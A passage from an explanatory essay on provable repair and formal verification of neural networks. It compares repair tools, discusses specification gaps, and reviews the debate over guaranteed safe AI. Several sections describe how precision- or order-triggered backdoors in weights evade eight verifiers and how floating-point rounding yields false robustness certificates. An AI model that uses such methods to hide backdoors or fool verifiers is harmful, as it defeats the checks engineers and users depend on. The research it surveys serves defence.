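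This route puts few restrictions on the repair. Engineers can change any layer and include old data in the loss, and they can use each violation the verifier finds to guide the next attempt. ProRepair repairs regions this way, and it repaired far more of the aircraft networks than APRNN, which constructs its proof. But the loop may never end. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that ProRepair is limited by its verifier. On a difficult region, it can keep splitting the inputs into smaller boxes without completing a proof. A stronger verifier let it handle regions with more dimensions.

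Proof by construction needs no such loop, but it has to restrict the repair, for example to one layer's weights or to a fixed activation pattern, so it can miss repairs that a less restricted search would find.

The guarantee also depends on correct software. REASSURE sometimes returned incorrect networks despite its theorems, and a separate verifier could have caught them. It seems sensible to verify the final network whatever the repair method, and to treat proof by construction mainly as a good way to find the weights.

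### The specification and the intention behind it

A proof covers only what the specification states. As an example for the aircraft networks, Ma and colleagues describe a rule requiring the network to report "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is farther away than a set distance and slower than a set speed. A network that provably follows this rule may still give dangerous advice about a fast intruder, or about one just inside the set distance. The proof also takes the network's five inputs as given, so it offers no protection if a sensor mismeasures the distance.

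Repair can make such gaps worse, because the algorithm looks for the easiest way to meet the written requirement. When *WARP* had no sentences to preserve, its repair reversed nearly all of the classifier's answers. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the general problem as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that normally tracks what people want may stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

Defenders of formal methods can reply that every repair has a specification of some kind, which in heuristic repair is implicit in the choice of examples. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that most approaches to AI safety face the same gap between intention and specification, and that different people can at least inspect a written specification. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't close the gap, since no proof can show that the engineers thought of every rule they needed.

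Repair specifications most often leave out the rule that other answers should stay the same. Minimising the weight change does not guarantee this, and minimal repairs have caused damage. In principle, an engineer can prove that other answers stay the same by joining the old and new networks into one that outputs the difference between their scores, then using a verifier to bound that difference over a region. The joint network has about twice as many neurons, which makes verification harder. Of the region-repair tools described earlier, only REASSURE has a theorem about answers that the specification does not list.

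### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verifiers treat a network's weights and sums as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and are rounded after each operation. In 32-bit single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which varies between machines and programs.

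Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to find inputs for which a verifier's claims were false. The verifier, MIPVerify, checks whether small alterations to an image can change its label. They attacked classifiers of digits and small photographs as follows:

1. Dim an image until the verifier only just declares it safe.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted alteration that comes closest to changing the label.
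3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, until rounding errors change the label.

The final image still lies within the limits the verifier had certified as safe. Different ways of computing the same network produce different rounding errors, so Jia and Rinard had to search for failures in each separately.

The smallest repairs are particularly vulnerable to rounding errors because they usually only just meet the specification. A large enough margin prevents this. If rounding can change each score by at most η, a score that leads by more than 2η will stay ahead.

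Someone who controls the weights can cause much larger errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added neurons to a digit classifier that detect how the computer does its arithmetic. One version got 98.11% of test digits right in 64-bit double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, run on a graphics card, got 0.11% right when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% with ten at a time.

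Szász and colleagues then gave such networks to eight verification tools. All eight missed the backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest of the backdoors triggered by the order of addition. Some orders of addition would trigger the latter, but it did not activate in any environment they tried. They do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they expect one to need strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed order of operations.

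The risk seems much smaller when nobody has tampered with the weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that computes with exact fractions and whose own code has a correctness proof. It certifies an image if no permitted alteration could erase the top score's lead. Murray found false certificates for all three ordinary image classifiers tested, but only for alterations of size 0.000002 or less. At the usual sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found no image that refuted a test image's certificate.

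Murray then added a million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier, and a compensating bias to the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two additions almost cancel, but in single precision, adding such a large number to the small values that matter rounds away their last digits. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. A similar change to a classifier of small photographs made at least 370 certificates (7.9%) false.

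Murray's own method also bounds how far rounding can move the outputs, for every input near the certified one. It rejected all the certificates known to be false and, on most of the models, few valid ones. An owner who trusts the source of the weights can therefore manage the problem with a margin and a bound of this kind. For weights from an untrusted supplier, a proof about real numbers isn't enough, and a repair tool that relies on one could leave the backdoor in place.

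### What a guarantee costs

In Ma and colleagues' tests, the accuracy lost and the computation needed varied widely between methods. One of their networks classified traffic signs with 97.6% accuracy. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method and APRNN both corrected all 50 backdoored images, as they guarantee, but accuracy on ordinary signs fell to 8.4% and 5.4%. The first repair took 100 minutes and the second almost six minutes. ProRepair took 1.5 seconds and left accuracy at 96.7%. On one larger set of images, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method could not finish repairing one type of network because it needed more than 256 GB of memory.

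The differences were smaller in correcting a network's errors on 100 distorted pictures of digits. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.4 points with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, 9.0 with APRNN and 1.8 with ProRepair. REASSURE lost no accuracy, but it fixed almost no errors on similar pictures and took more than an hour on average. ProRepair's developers ran these comparisons, so independent tests might be less favourable to it. Still, provable repair of classifiers this size no longer has to be slow or greatly reduce accuracy.

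Ma and colleagues estimate that complete verifiers can handle networks with hundreds of neurons, and that verifiers based on approximate bounds can handle about 100,000. Even Mistral-7B, a small language model by current standards, has about 459,000 hidden neurons in its feed-forward layers alone, and it computes them again for every token. The largest openly available models have around a trillion weights. Provable repair has reached BERT, which has about 110 million weights, but *WARP* leaves models that generate text to future work, partly because the gap between a right and a wrong label may need a new definition for those models.

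Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for useful verification. Murray mentions recent work that applies the simplest kind of robustness certificate to models with billions of parameters, so size alone doesn't rule out every proof. But these certificates cover small numerical changes to a model's input, and two wordings of the same request can be numerically far apart. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and no simple numerical region contains exactly the harmful requests.

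### What would "harmful answer" mean?

Even with unlimited computing power, a company that wanted to prove its chatbot never gives harmful answers would still need to specify what counts as harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this case and find no easy solution. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person and the world, so defining harm directly would require a very detailed model of both. The company could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but it would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from the network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

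Another option is to evaluate the answers with a second neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications written in logic but using neural networks to recognise human concepts. At best, a proof could then show that the second network accepts every answer. The proof would not cover that network's errors, and a repair optimised for acceptance might well exploit them.

Narrower rules are easier to state. For example, "Never output this password" is exact, although it doesn't forbid the model from spelling the password backwards. A simple filter can also enforce such a rule without changing the weights.

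### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

The proofs discussed so far concern a network's inputs and outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what an AI system does in the world. Their family of approaches, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing is near the bottom. They think strong guarantees require at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered.

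Such a guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be reliable without being precise. For instance, a model might only give an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature. If the temperature always stays below that limit, a proof based on it is valid, even though the model can't predict the exact temperature. The reply also proposes monitors that switch to a cautious backup system when observations contradict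 the model.

People disagree about how far this idea extends. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a proof that a DNA sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. According to the reply, one could rule out infection by checking whether any of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, though this rule would also forbid some useful gene therapies. But the check would cover only infection, and a sequence could also do harm by coding for a toxin. The reply seems right that cautious rules can avoid simulating a whole body, but it does not show that anyone can write such a rule for harm in general.

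The two sides disagree less about chatbots. According to the reply, guaranteed safe AI isn't promising for them, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. It recommends the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as the control of electrical grids and supply chains.

Later work has not settled the dispute over world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents should learn models that can both make predictions and be formally analyzed. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to use, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

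There may also be limits that no world model can remove. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible under strict definitions. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. The result doesn't apply to a network that only advises aircraft to turn left or right.

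Some of the approach's main supporters have since changed their priorities. Dalrymple directed a programme on it at ARIA, a British government research funder. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for this work because Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the programme moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as its first focus. Ammann also thinks countries are now less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

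As AI takes over more of the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. Ammann doubts that a direct proof is feasible for a neural network that controls a power grid, and suggests searching for a certificate instead. One example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the grid. If the number always falls until the grid is stable, the grid must settle down. Finding such a function is harder than checking it, so AI can do the search and a small trusted program can do the check.

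Proofs about ordinary software are further along. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites seL4, a fully verified microkernel (the core of an operating system), but notes that such proofs have taken much expert labour. Dalrymple suggests in ARIA's interview that AI may make this work faster and cheaper. These proofs concern code that people wrote to a stated design, with precisely defined operations, so they do not show that anyone can prove comparable properties of a language model's trained weights.

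### Guards around an unrepaired network

Proofs about ordinary software can still help with neural networks, because engineers can put a small verified program around an unverified network. For the toy network, the program could replace any output above 2 with 2. The combined system would meet the specification everywhere on the square and leave every correct output unchanged, which none of the repairs discussed earlier achieved. In an aircraft system, a similar guard could choose the highest-scoring advisory that a safety rule permits whenever the rule covers the encounter.

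A guard therefore weakens the argument's conclusion even where all four premises are true. It works when the program can check the rule from one input and one output. It is much harder to write for a rule that compares answers to different inputs, such as a requirement to treat all similar people alike. A guard also can't correct similar errors that the rule doesn't cover, while a repair may correct some of them.

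### Uses that meet all four premises

The best candidates for provable repair are small networks that take a few numbers as input, must follow an exact rule, and work where a rare failure could be disastrous. Aircraft collision avoidance is the clearest case, and small networks that control industrial equipment probably qualify too. Even in these cases, engineers should measure how many other answers the repair changed.

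The argument for provable repair can apply to loan decisions if the lender must treat similar people alike and can define "similar" exactly. Current proofs cover only the groups of people the lender lists, so they do not yet establish fairness for every applicant.

For image classifiers, the argument's premises hold when the danger is a tiny change to the pixels of known images, but not when the classifier must recognise every stop sign in snow, because nobody can specify all the pictures that count. Nobody can specify all of a chatbot's possible harmful answers either, and chatbots are also far too large for current methods of provable repair.
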